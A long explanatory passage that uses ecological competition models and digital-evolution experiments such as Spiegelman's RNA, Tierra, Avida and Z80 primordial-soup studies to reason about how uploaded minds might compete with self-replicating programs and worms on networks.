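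Growth rate drops out of these conditions partly because the model assumes that a species that grows faster also loses more growth to each competitor, since r<sub>1</sub> multiplies the whole bracket. Song and colleagues (2020) note that common measures of coexistence scale the competition coefficients by growth rate, which removes any independent role for growth rate. Suppose instead that each member of species 2 reduces the growth of species 1 by a fixed amount, b<sub>12</sub>, and the growth of its own species by b<sub>22</sub>. Species 2 alone then settles at r<sub>2</sub>/b<sub>22</sub>, and species 1 can invade only if r<sub>1</sub> is greater than b<sub>12</sub>r<sub>2</sub>/b<sub>22</sub>, so a higher growth rate does help.

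Copying speed matters much more in a network where programs are under constant attack than in one where they merely crowd each other. If owners delete half of all unauthorised copies every hour, slow and fast copiers lose the same share. A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds could easily make up the loss as long as it still had machines to infect, but an upload that needed 22 hours to copy itself would probably be deleted before it finished.

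Real populations don't always follow the equations. In the 1960s, Thomas Park and his colleagues kept two competing species of flour beetle together in 25 cultures. One species or the other died out in 24 of them, but both survived in the remaining culture for 960 days, more than 30 generations. The two-species equations cannot produce both outcomes under the same conditions. With three or more species, which any real network would have, changing their relative growth rates can make a stable community unstable.

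### Living on less

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't include the resource that species compete for. The American ecologist David Tilman proposed a rule based on how much of it each species needs. He used R* for the minimum amount that must be available for a population's births to balance its deaths. When several species depend on one scarce resource, the species with the lowest R* should displace the rest.

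One kind of program might hold its numbers steady when 5% of a network's processing time is free, while another kind needs only 1%. Alone in the network, the first kind multiplies until only 5% is free. When the second kind arrives, it keeps multiplying until only 1% is free. At that level, the first kind loses copies faster than it can replace them. The second kind therefore wins even if it copies itself more slowly, although winning takes longer.

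A rule that lets any program use any free processing time favours compact programs. A 400-byte program can run in a gap of a few milliseconds on an old office computer, while a 100-terabyte upload needs the fast memory of more than a thousand high-end graphics processors, connected closely enough to exchange signals between its neurons. Small programs could fill the network until there were gaps everywhere but no space large enough for one upload. They could do this even if they copied themselves slowly, as long as each copy needed fewer resources than the upload.

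Frequent deletion raises a program's R*. In the simplest version of Tilman's model, the number of new copies per hour is proportional to the free processing time, so R* equals the rate of loss divided by the copying rate per unit of free time. If one program copies itself 100 times as fast as another but owners delete it 200 times as often, the faster program needs twice as much free time to keep its numbers steady. A well-protected slow copier can therefore have the lower R*, if the gaps are large enough for it to run in.

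An upload could reduce the processing it needs by running more slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, it would need about a hundredth as much, and a day would seem to it like a quarter of an hour. It would still need nearly all of its memory. It could also wait on a disk without using any processing time, much as some bacteria survive bad conditions as spores. Unlike a spore, which germinates when conditions improve, a stored upload would need another program or a person to start it.

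According to the same theory, two species that depend on two resources can coexist only if each has the lower R* for a different one. An upload and a worm might differ in this way if the upload could earn money and the worm could use unguarded processing time. Experiments on plankton have often supported Tilman's predictions, but ecologists have tested them less in other kinds of organism.

### Fast lives and slow lives

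In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson named two kinds of selection, r-selection and K-selection. In a habitat that is empty or often disturbed, r-selection favours organisms that multiply quickly, since there is room for all their offspring. In a crowded and stable habitat, K-selection favours organisms that can live and breed on scarce resources. Later biologists described r-selected species, such as fruit flies, as small animals that breed early and give little care to their many offspring. They described K-selected species, such as elephants, as large animals that breed late and care closely for a few.

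On this scheme, Slammer is an extreme case of r-selection, and an upload looks more like an elephant. Fast copiers should do best when new machines have just come online or a crash has emptied the old ones, and should lose their advantage as the network fills up. Slammer's first few minutes went roughly as the scheme predicts. Its speed was decisive while almost every vulnerable machine was still uninfected, but once its copies saturated the network connections, sending packets faster achieved little.

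Biologists have criticised the scheme heavily since the 1970s, partly because the traits don't always go together. An oak tree is huge and lives for centuries, but it drops enormous numbers of acorns and looks after none of them. K is also a different sort of quantity from r, because carrying capacity is a property of a whole population and its surroundings, whereas a tendency to breed early is something an individual can inherit.

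Life histories also depend on more than crowding. In Trinidad, guppies that share their streams with predators of adult fish mature earlier and have more and smaller young than guppies elsewhere. When researchers moved some of them to streams without those predators, their descendants evolved to mature later. Many biologists have therefore replaced the two letters with models based on how likely an organism is to die at each age and how many offspring it has at that age.

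An upload would fit neither of the old categories, because it would be enormous but its copies would start out as adults. How fast it needed to copy itself would depend on how long the copies lasted. If owners wiped most stolen machines within a day, only an upload that began copying at once would leave a lineage there. On a protected machine that ran for thirty years, an upload would need to make only one successful copy to keep the population steady, and it could spend the rest of its time on other things.

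### Animals among bacteria

Small size and fast copying don't by themselves decide what survives, since animals have lived among much smaller and faster-reproducing organisms for more than half a billion years. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, while a human generation takes about 25 years, so the bacterium reproduces some 650,000 times as fast. Slammer copies itself only 9,400 times as fast as the example upload. A person also weighs more than 10<sup>16</sup> times as much as a bacterium, while the upload is only 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> times as long as a 400-byte program.

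Bacteria haven't lost either. By one common estimate, they contain about 35 times as much carbon as all animals. Large organisms have lasted without getting most of the resources.

Animals and bacteria often live on different things, as the hydra and people do. A hawk can see a vole from the air and catch it, which no bacterium can do. A living vole is rich food that bacteria mostly cannot use, because its skin, stomach acid and immune system keep them out. Bacteria copy themselves fast enough to consume much of the vole's body within days or weeks, but they usually cannot do so until it dies and these defences stop working.

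The immune system also shows how a slow breeder can resist fast ones. The human body makes vast numbers of white blood cells whose receptors differ at random. A cell whose receptor fits an invader multiplies within days, and some of its descendants mutate and fit even better. A person who will have only two children therefore carries a population of cells that can evolve almost as fast as an infection. An upload could similarly rely on small programs that copy themselves and hunt intruders. Leitl expected something like this in 1998, when he wrote that an upload would evolve, distribute itself and have "appropriate defenses". He thought uploads would endanger humanity, not the reverse.

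Some small organisms help the larger ones they live in. A human body contains roughly as many bacteria as human cells, and many of those in the gut break down food that people cannot digest. Cows depend even more on their microbes and could not live on grass without them. The mitochondria that power animal cells descend from bacteria that moved into larger cells well over a billion years ago. Small programs that did tasks for an upload in return for processing time could be useful in the same way, and the upload might come to depend on them.

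None of this protects every individual or every species. The plague bacterium killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, though the survivors' descendants repopulated the continent. A microscopic fungus that attacks amphibians' skin has spread around the world, partly through trade in live animals, and has probably driven dozens of species to extinction. Those species had no earlier exposure to the fungus, just as the first uploads would have no earlier exposure to computer worms.

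Some bacteria have also lost genes they didn't need. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most abundant organisms in the sea, lives in surface water where food is scarce and conditions change little. It has only about 1,350 genes, compared with more than 4,000 in *E. coli*. Its ancestors lost many genes, probably because they took nitrogen and phosphorus to copy and were of little use there. Digital organisms have also become shorter in some experiments.

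*Pelagibacter* is slow, however. It takes a day or more to divide, and *E. coli* can go through 72 generations in that time. It seems to do well because it can live on very little, as Tilman's rule would predict. But its small genome is a disadvantage when conditions change. When food suddenly becomes plentiful, *Pelagibacter* cannot take full advantage of it, while bacteria with more genes can often grow much faster. If networks were as poor in resources and as stable as *Pelagibacter*'s habitat, an upload that ran unneeded mental functions might lose to one that had dropped them. But if a network's software, prices and threats kept changing, some of those functions could become useful again.

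The comparison between uploads and animals is weakest when it comes to food. Animals eat grass, voles and other things that free-living microbes cannot easily get at, but every program needs processing time, and a processor that can run an upload can also run a computer worm. Bacteria in an animal's gut usually take only part of its food, whereas a program that gains control of a machine's operating system can stop every other program on it at once.

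Uploads and worms might still have separate niches if they had access to different machines. Slammer could run only on computers with an unpatched copy of one database program, well under 0.1% of the machines on the Internet at the time. An upload would need a large cluster whose owner had agreed to run it or accepted payment. Under these conditions, an upload could use few of the machines open to a worm, and a worm would need a flaw in the cluster's software to displace the upload.

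## What happens to programs when they evolve?

The equations for competition treat each species as fixed, but copies can change while they compete. Since the 1960s, researchers have let molecules and small programs copy themselves with errors for many generations. Some lost nearly everything they didn't need for copying. Others grew and gained new abilities. The outcome depended largely on what the environment rewarded, which the experimenters had usually chosen.

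### Shrinking in a test tube

The best-known case of shrinking happened in test tubes, with RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. RNA is a chain molecule similar to DNA. It carries the virus's genes, and an enzyme called a replicase copies it. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the virus's RNA in a tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of RNA. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and they repeated the process, making 74 transfers in all. They gradually cut the time in each tube to five minutes, so that the molecules that finished copying first supplied most of the next sample.

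In nature, the virus's RNA has to carry the genes for its coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube it needed neither, since the experimenters supplied the replicase and moved the RNA themselves. It only had to keep whatever the replicase needed to recognise and copy it. A shorter chain takes less time to copy, so a molecule that had accidentally lost a useless stretch left more copies than its neighbours.

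After the fourth transfer, the RNA could no longer produce infectious virus. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length. The replicase now made RNA 2.6 times as fast as it had from the original, and because each molecule was shorter, it produced about 15 times as many molecules in the same time.

Many retellings give a more dramatic figure. In *Viruses and Evolution*, a review article, the RNA shrinks from 4,217 nucleotides, the links of the chain, to 218 in 74 generations, which would be a loss of 95%. Another review, *In vivo, in vitro and in silico*, has it shrinking from 3,300 to 470. The 1967 paper reports a percentage and a molecular weight, but *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) says the molecule kept 550 of its original 3,600 nucleotides. Later sequencing showed that the virus's RNA is about 4,200 nucleotides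 long, which explains the higher starting figure. The 218 probably belongs to a different RNA, which Spiegelman's laboratory described in 1972.

The 74 "generations" were transfers, not rounds of copying. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so the molecules had to double between three and four times in each tube to maintain their numbers, or about 270 times over the whole experiment.

Levisohn and Spiegelman then cut the supply of one building block, CTP, to 2% of the usual amount and later to 1%. After 50 transfers they had a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes at the 1% level, compared with 1.81 minutes for a variant they had selected for speed under normal conditions. The new variant was no shorter and didn't contain noticeably less CTP. It also copied faster than the older variant when any of the other three building blocks was scarce, so the researchers suspected that it folded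 differently and made the enzyme work better.

They also selected a variant that tolerated tubercidin, a drug that slows the copying of RNA. With the drug present, the variant doubled in 2.0 minutes, while its parent took 4.1. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that Spiegelman's group got a similar result with another inhibitor, ethidium bromide. After 25 transfers, the RNA had changed at three points and become more resistant. So even for molecules that did nothing except get copied, shrinking was only one way to leave more copies, and once the RNA was short, other changes mattered more.

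The RNA could lose the gene for replicase only because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *RNA World Modeling* describes a more recent system in which the RNA has to encode its own replicase, and the experimenters supply bacterial machinery that makes the protein. Parasitic RNAs still spread by using the enzyme that host RNAs encode, but they cannot replace the hosts permanently, because without hosts no new enzyme would be made. Hosts and parasites alternated as the more common kind.

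Sotala has used Spiegelman's result as an analogy for the future of human minds. An upload would be like the 1967 RNA if it received everything it needed regardless of what it did, and its success depended only on how soon its next copy was ready. An upload that had to earn its computing time would be more like the RNA that makes its own enzyme, because it could not lose the abilities it used to earn that time.

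### Parasites and resistance in Tierra

Ray's Tierra system is a computer simulated in software. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, explains why he didn't let his programs evolve directly on a real machine. They might have become viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. (He later built a version of Tierra that ran across networked computers.)

Ray also wanted code that could withstand more random errors than ordinary programs, so he gave Tierra only 32 kinds of instruction and used labels instead of numerical addresses. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact location where the processor should go next. In Tierra, a jump comes with a short pattern such as 0001, and the processor goes to the nearest place in memory that has the opposite pattern, 1110. If the nearest match is inside another program, the processor runs that program's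 code.

Each run began with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, in a memory that could hold 60,000. It was originally a tool for debugging the simulator, as *The Tierran Ancestor*, a page on Ray's website, recounts, and it could do nothing except copy itself:

1. It found the labels at its beginning and end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserved a free block of memory of that length.
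3. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It executed a "divide" instruction, which gave the copy its own simulated processor.
5. It went back to step 2 and made another copy.

The first copy took 839 steps of computing and each later one took 813.

Tierra introduced errors in three ways. It flipped random bits anywhere in memory, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed. It flipped bits during copying, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also occasionally executed instructions slightly wrong, so that a command to add one might add two. The copying errors alone would have altered between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies.

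After about 400,000 instructions, the memory was 80% full, and a routine called the reaper began to delete programs. New programs joined the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always removed the one at the top. A program moved up a place when it made an error, and could move down when it correctly executed one of two difficult instructions. Badly written programs were therefore deleted sooner, but even good ones usually reached the top eventually. When the memory first filled up, most programs had time to copy themselves only once.

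Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In the ancestor, the label 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, roughly halfway through the program, and 1110 marks the program's end. One parasite arose when a single flipped bit changed 1100 to 1110. The mutant therefore measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, and copied only those 45 into its offspring.

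The 45-instruction offspring had no copying routine, so it could not reproduce alone. But while Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another, it let them read and run one another's code. When this parasite called for a copying routine, the processor searched the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away. If it found an intact program, it used that program's routine to copy the parasite.

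The parasite did not damage the host directly, but it competed with the host for memory and could copy itself faster. It still couldn't eliminate the hosts, because once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within range. Their calls failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered, followed by the parasites.

Hosts also evolved resistance. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two members of one 79-instruction strain, the parasite copied itself a few times and then died out. In the same test with the ancestor, host and parasite coexisted indefinitely. In some runs, resistant hosts were the majority for long periods, until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could live on them.

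Other hosts exploited the parasites. One of these "hyper-parasites" had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite's processor entered the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine didn't send it back. It loaded the processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, so the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

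In these cases, the defenders were almost twice as long as the parasites they defeated and no longer than the ancestor. Resistance came from small changes to existing code, so a large program doesn't necessarily have to grow to keep out small ones. The conflict continued after the hyper-parasites took over. They gave way to 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only beside others of their kind. Then 27-instruction cheaters evolved, which took control of the processor as it passed between these neighbours.

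A parasite could help longer programs survive. Ray switched off mutation and put self-copying programs of 20 different lengths together, under conditions that favoured short ones. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. He repeated the trial with one 45-instruction parasite added, and after 35 million instructions 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. This was probably because the parasite did the most harm to the most common hosts, which were crowding out the rest.

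Length also mattered less than how much computing a program needed to make each copy. In contests between two kinds of program, those with 79 and 80 instructions reached a stable balance. A 93-instruction program lost to the 79-instruction one after about six million instructions had run. But an 89-instruction program that used about 40% more computing than normal for each copy disappeared after fewer than a million.

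### How the sharing of processor time shaped program size

The programs in Tierra took turns using the real processor, and Ray could set how many instructions each one ran per turn. The ancestor was 80 instructions long, and to copy itself it had to execute about ten instructions for every instruction in its code. Suppose a 160-instruction program is equally efficient. If every program runs 20 instructions per turn, the ancestor needs about 40 turns to make a copy, and the longer program needs about 80. If each program runs as many instructions per turn as it contains, both need about ten turns. If doubling a program's length more than doubles the instructions it runs per turn, the longer program finishes first.

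In Tierra, the number of instructions a program could run per turn was proportional to its length raised to a chosen power. The programs that evolved differed greatly depending on that power.

| Instructions per turn | Size that the rule favours | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all programs, or rising more slowly than length | Small | Many short parasites |
| In proportion to length | Neither | Lengths in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then a sudden shift to between 400 and 800 |
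| Rising faster than length | Large | Steady growth, usually levelling off in the upper hundreds, but passing 23,000 in one run |

In the middle row, where length carried no direct penalty, communities of short programs lasted a long time but eventually gave way to communities of programs five to ten times as long. The change took only one or two million instructions. This result counts against the idea that evolving programs always shrink. The longer programs presumably had some advantage in copying themselves or exploiting others, but the rise in length alone doesn't show what it was.

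Growth also made the programs more vulnerable to copying errors. Two of the communities died out soon after the dominant length rose from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray had not lowered the error rates as the programs grew. At those rates, a 1,400-instruction program would have had between 0.6 and 1.4 errors in an average copy, so few of its offspring could have been intact. An upload would be safer from this kind of decline, because computers copy files almost perfectly.

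People would also choose the rule for sharing processor time on a real machine. Many operating systems divide it roughly equally among the programs waiting to run. This rule is closest to the top row of the table. If an upload had to share its processors this way with 99 copies of a worm, it would run at a hundredth of its normal speed. If a data centre sold processor time instead, an upload could buy as much as it could afford, however long its code was.

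### When complex functions paid

Tierra's programs could leave more copies only by copying themselves more efficiently, avoiding deletion or exploiting one another. In Avida, a similar system from the 1990s, experimenters can also reward programs for doing useful calculations. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how complicated abilities evolve.

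Each population began with 3,600 identical programs on a grid. Each program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Every new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent. About one copy in five contained an error. Avida gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that long programs would not be disadvantaged by taking longer to copy.

A program in Avida could increase its share of processor time by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit numbers that it read from its surroundings. The two simplest functions each doubled the share, and the most complex, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is nand, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU.

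The rewards multiplied one another, so a program that performed all nine functions would get 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none. A program that copied itself very efficiently but performed none of the functions could not compete with one that performed several.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 in which only EQU brought a reward, and it evolved in none of them, even though these populations produced an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the first set. Without the simpler rewards, the programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. But a program with half the code for EQU gained nothing from it, so selection did not preserve that code.

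No particular simple function was necessary for EQU to evolve, though. The experimenters also ran ten populations in each of 36 environments where they withheld the reward for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, a proportion only slightly lower than when they rewarded every function.

In one population, researchers traced the line of descent from the ancestor to the most common program at the end. The EQU function appeared after 111 steps, each an offspring that differed from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the new function. The program also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions it already performed.

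The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed one of the simplest functions and reduced the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had the exact code that resulted. But when the experimenters undid that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU, the ability disappeared. A process that kept only immediate improvements would have missed this route.

Programs that gained a complex function usually got worse at something else. In 13 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that produced EQU also made the program less efficient at copying itself. In 20 of the 23, the same mutation would have reduced fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. The ability lasted because the reward was so large that programs that lost it left few descendants.

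Avida therefore shows that complexity can spread among programs that also compete to copy themselves, but the result depends on the experimenters' steep rewards. Uploads could benefit in a similar way if customers pay well for something that only a human-like mind can do. Avida also rewarded programs for their answers, regardless of how they reached them, and many different pieces of code performed EQU. A market for an upload's work might likewise preserve the skill but not the rest of the mind.

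Parasites can lead their hosts to evolve complexity even when harder functions earn no larger reward. Zaman and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, added parasites to Avida that took processor time from their hosts. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same logic functions. A host could therefore escape by switching to functions that the parasites around it did not perform. Returning to a simple function was seldom safe, because some parasites could still perform the functions that earlier hosts had used. Hosts that evolved with parasites ended up with more complex functions than hosts that evolved alone.

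In Tierra, by contrast, hosts became resistant without getting longer. The difference may come from the rule for infection. In Zaman's experiment, performing a harder calculation made a host harder to infect, whereas a worm on a real computer exploits a software flaw that being good at calculation does not fix. Parasites would make uploads more complex only if the added complexity helped uploads resist infection.

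### Copiers that nobody wrote

A person wrote the ancestor in both Tierra and Avida, but elsewhere self-copying programs have arisen from random code, as groups of self-copying states did in Barricelli's work in the 1950s. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 random 64-byte programs in a very small programming language. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and cut it in half again. The code could change as it ran, because its instructions could copy bytes from one place to another. Nothing in the system measured success, but in about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds.

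The group found that the same thing could happen in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used Z80 code to study what happens when programs can also gain from solving problems. They filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, and assigned each grid a different polynomial, such as 2n or n<sup>2</sup> + n. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one of its bytes changed at random.

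Before a program could interact with a partner, the system tested it on three values of its polynomial. If it got all three right, it was almost certain to interact, with a small deduction from its chance for the computing time it had used. If it failed, it had a 30% chance of interacting. For each interaction, the system joined the two programs, ran them for up to 512 instructions, and put the two halves back in their places. Correct answers therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the system never did the copying, so the program's own code had to be able to do it.

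The first successful copiers, called Load–Push programs, wrote themselves into the partner's space two bytes at a time. Each step needed its own pair of instructions, so the copying code filled all 32 bytes of the program. As these programs spread, they replaced programs that could solve polynomials, and the number of solved tasks fell.

Later, programs that used the Z80 instruction LDIR took over. LDIR copies a whole block of memory, so a working copier could be four bytes long. That left the other 28 bytes for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose again. Solving tasks gave these programs more chances to interact, so the task code and the compact copying code spread together.

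LDIR programs also took over when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, though more slowly. They tolerated mutations better than Load–Push programs because they used fewer bytes for copying. In the four-byte version, seven out of eight random changes would fall outside the copying code, and the program would still copy all 32 bytes. Load–Push programs used nearly every byte in the copying process.

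The researchers then disabled LDIR and two related instructions, and a new kind of copier evolved, based on an instruction that moves one byte at a time. This copier needed a loop, and the researchers' standard version was 11 bytes long. It consistently replaced the Load–Push programs when there were tasks, but without tasks it had not finished doing so after ten million rounds. The chance to gain from other abilities favoured copying code that left room for them.

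Spiegelman's RNA lost everything except what it needed to be copied, whereas in this experiment the copying code shrank and code for other abilities filled the space. The experimenters had fixed the programs' length at 32 bytes, so the programs could not shrink as a whole. If shorter programs had been possible, some might have dropped the arithmetic and copied themselves faster, but we can't tell from this experiment whether they would have outcompeted the rest.

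The system also penalized running time. When Cicala and colleagues increased the penalty, programs solved tasks about as often as before but began to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early during the test but kept running when they interacted with a partner, because they had to keep running to copy themselves. The processor register that held the test input was always zero during an interaction, and the code had evolved to use this difference, although nobody had intended the register as a signal.

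As in Avida, easier tasks helped programs evolve solutions to harder ones. When programs on different grids never met, they solved only polynomials without squares or cubes, the simplest kind. When 5% of the pairings were with partners drawn from all the grids, solutions to one task could spread and become the starting point for another, and programs evolved the ability to calculate squares and cubes. Putting all 524,288 programs on one task at a time did not have this effect, even though each task then had 32 times as many programs.

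In a final comparison, the system itself copied programs exactly, so they no longer needed copying code. These programs solved more of the harder tasks than the ones that had to copy themselves. An upload would be more like the programs that the system copied, because an operating system can copy a file that contains no copying code. The upload would therefore not have to give up any part of its mind to make room for that code.

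### From short programs to minds

The longest programs that evolved in Tierra had a little over 23,000 five-bit instructions, or about 14 kilobytes. An upload of 100 terabytes would be about seven billion times as large. None of the programs in these experiments learned anything during its life or planned ahead, and none could buy more memory or ask a person for help. The experiments therefore can't test whether a mind's abilities would make up for its size.

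There is reason to doubt that an upload would shrink the way Spiegelman's RNA did. That RNA and the programs in Tierra did little except copy themselves, so copying faster was a large part of their success. An upload might run for a year between copies. If it took 22 hours to copy, halving its length would save 11 hours a year. Halving the processing it needed would save much more. At the $1,700 an hour implied by the lowest estimate, an upload would cost about $15 million a year to run, so halving its processing would save about $7.5 million a year.

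Competition among uploads would therefore probably select more strongly for using less computation than for being shorter. The closest experimental parallel is Cicala's system, which penalized running time and in which programs saved time by stopping when they had finished. An upload could similarly pause between jobs without losing memories or emotions. If that did not save enough computation, it would have to simplify its processing, possibly including parts of the mind that people care about.

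Evolution by random mutation would also be extremely slow in uploads, much slower than deliberate editing. The Avida experiments ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. At 22 hours per copy, an upload population would take 40 years to go through that many.

The difference in speed matters more for defence. Tierra's hosts took about twice as long to copy themselves as their parasites, so resistant hosts could evolve in time. If the hosts had been thousands of times slower, the parasites could have changed many times before the hosts changed once. Uploads would therefore need something like an immune system, or people who could update their defences quickly.

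The small programs in these systems have not evolved into anything close to a mind. According to Taylor and colleagues, many such systems produce a burst of new behaviour and then stop producing anything qualitatively new. They suspect that for evolution to continue, digital worlds need more features of real ecosystems, such as a better account of energy and matter. In Cicala's system, the length limit by itself restricted what could evolve. If programs on a network met similar limits, uploads would face competitors that copied themselves quickly and became good at exploiting one another, but did little else.

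## Could self-replicating programs evolve and spread on real networks?

Evolution is much harder on a real network than in Tierra or Avida, which researchers designed for programs to evolve in, because engineers design ordinary computers to copy files exactly, stop faulty programs and keep each program out of the others' memory. People can still write programs that spread on real networks.

### Exact copies and fragile code

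Ordinary computers make far fewer copying errors than experimenters introduced in Tierra and Avida. Manufacturers typically rate a hard disk to misread no more than one bit in 10<sup>14</sup>, and the disk normally reports the failure instead of passing on a wrong bit. Even if every misread bit produced a mutant, only about one in 30 billion copies of a 400-byte program would differ from its parent.

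At the same rate, a 100-terabyte upload would pick up about eight errors per copy. Software would catch nearly all of them by comparing checksums, short numbers calculated from the data before and after copying. The rest would probably do no harm, since a slightly wrong value for one synapse in 10<sup>14</sup> should make no difference to a mind. An error in the program that runs the brain model could be more serious, but that program would be a tiny part of the upload.

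Random changes are much more likely to break a worm than a Tierra program. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995), a magazine article about self-copying programs, reports that a single random change to ordinary code almost always makes it crash. Ray designed Tierra to avoid this. *Tierra Tutorial* (Ray and Hart, 1999) explains that no instruction could crash the simulated machine. If an instruction failed, it had no effect and the processor went on to the next one. Most instructions also made sense whatever came before or after them.

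Random changes may break ordinary code less often than "almost always". In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, and more than 30% of the changes left a program still passing all its tests. The tests may have missed some of the damage, and a tiny worm has less spare code than a large application. The Z80 experiments also showed that self-copying programs can evolve in a real processor's machine code, although the system around them limited how long each program ran and carried on when one failed. Ordinary code can evolve where errors occur and the system tolerates failures, but real networks introduce hardly any errors, and owners soon notice a server that keeps crashing.

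### Where new viruses come from

Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, concluded that no computer virus evolved in the usual sense, and that programmers were the only source of change. By then there were several thousand known viruses, most of them for MS-DOS, the operating system of most personal computers at the time. Some had more than a dozen variants, which might differ from one another by only two or three instructions. People had made these mutant-like variants by editing the viruses to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage.

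Some viruses did alter their own copies. Spafford points out that this changed the code's form but not what it did, and that a programmer had determined the pattern of changes. His closest example of natural variation is from the Macintosh, where two strains of one virus could interact to produce infections unlike either of them. Most of these "offspring" could not reproduce.

Viruses also seemed to compete. One called Den Zuk searched for copies of an older virus, Brain, and overwrote them. Others marked the programs they had infected so that other copies would not infect them again. Both behaviours resemble those of animals, but programmers had written them into the viruses.

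Spafford thought that a virus capable of evolving would have to be enormous, probably bigger than the operating system, so few machines could run it. He gives no calculation, and Tierra's ancestor, with only 80 instructions, is evidence against him, because a program needs no special machinery to evolve if the errors come from outside it.

Dibbell describes a partial exception to Spafford's rule. Mark Ludwig, a physicist who studied viruses at home in Arizona, published a program in 1993 that let a virus pass on features that had helped it escape detection. His viruses had heritable variation, and antivirus software selected among them. But only their disguises evolved, within a range that Ludwig had written, and they didn't acquire new ways of spreading. (Ludwig also concluded from his experiments that Darwinian evolution could not have produced life on Earth, which few biologists would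 accept.)

Fifteen years later, Iliopoulos, Adami and Szor wrote in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008) that each new malicious program still generally kept its ancestor's function and changed only its appearance. They argued that programs able to change their own function were possible in theory, and that defenders should prepare for them.

Selection can act on malicious software even if people write every line. Programmers reuse what worked and drop what failed, so successful features become more common, as in selective breeding. A programmer can also add a new function all at once, without the long series of small steps that EQU needed in Avida. On today's networks, people who write worms would therefore be a greater threat to uploads than mutation in the worms themselves.

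### A nature reserve for programs

Ray (1995), in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, suggested running Tierra on thousands of volunteers' computers to see whether evolution could produce more complex programs if it had more space. Ray wrote that on a single machine, complex programs could not beat a simple one of 20 to 60 bytes that copied itself quickly, because programs didn't need to do anything more complicated. On a network, they would have to deal with more than copying themselves.

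Tierra would run at low priority on each machine, so the organisms would get only the processing time that the owner wasn't using, usually more at night. An organism might do well by moving around the planet to stay in the dark, but if every organism moved to the same idle machine, each would get very little. Ray hoped that these conditions would favour organisms that could sense their surroundings and choose where to go. Once they became more complex, they would also have to adapt to one another. He compared the reserve to a rainforest on white sand, where the physical environment is little more than sand, air, water and sunlight, but hundreds of thousands of species live by adapting mainly to other species.

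People would then search the reserve for useful programs, as their ancestors had found rice and silk moths in the wild. They would breed the promising ones, remove their ability to copy themselves, and sell them. Ray thought evolution might produce programs that could find their way around a network, but he didn't expect it to produce good accounting software.

The organisms could run only on Tierra's simulated machine, and to a real computer they were just data. Ray compared Tierra to an email program, which carries messages written by uncontrollable and sometimes malicious humans without causing trouble on the network. The comparison now looks weak, because within a few years worms were spreading by email, usually when someone opened an attachment and so ran it as a program. Tierra's organisms had no similar way to run directly on the host computer. Ray also planned strict limits on how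 much each organism could send, and Sun Microsystems hired an independent security expert to review the project.

Ray worried more about the volunteers. He expected them to shut Tierra down within days, weeks or months if they got nothing in return. Danny Hillis, whose computer company had supported Ray's work, doubted that enough people would join. Dibbell reports that Hillis thought the main obstacle was political, because people dislike giving up control of their machines even when they aren't using them. Millions of people did later donate spare processing time to SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, but they understood its purpose and could withdraw whenever they liked.

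### What happened in Network Tierra

The trial, called Network Tierra, used about 150 computers in Japan, the United States and Europe. Tierra went to sleep on a machine for ten minutes whenever the user touched the keyboard or mouse, and any organism sent there during that time was lost. Over one 48-hour period, Ray found that 37% of the machines were asleep.

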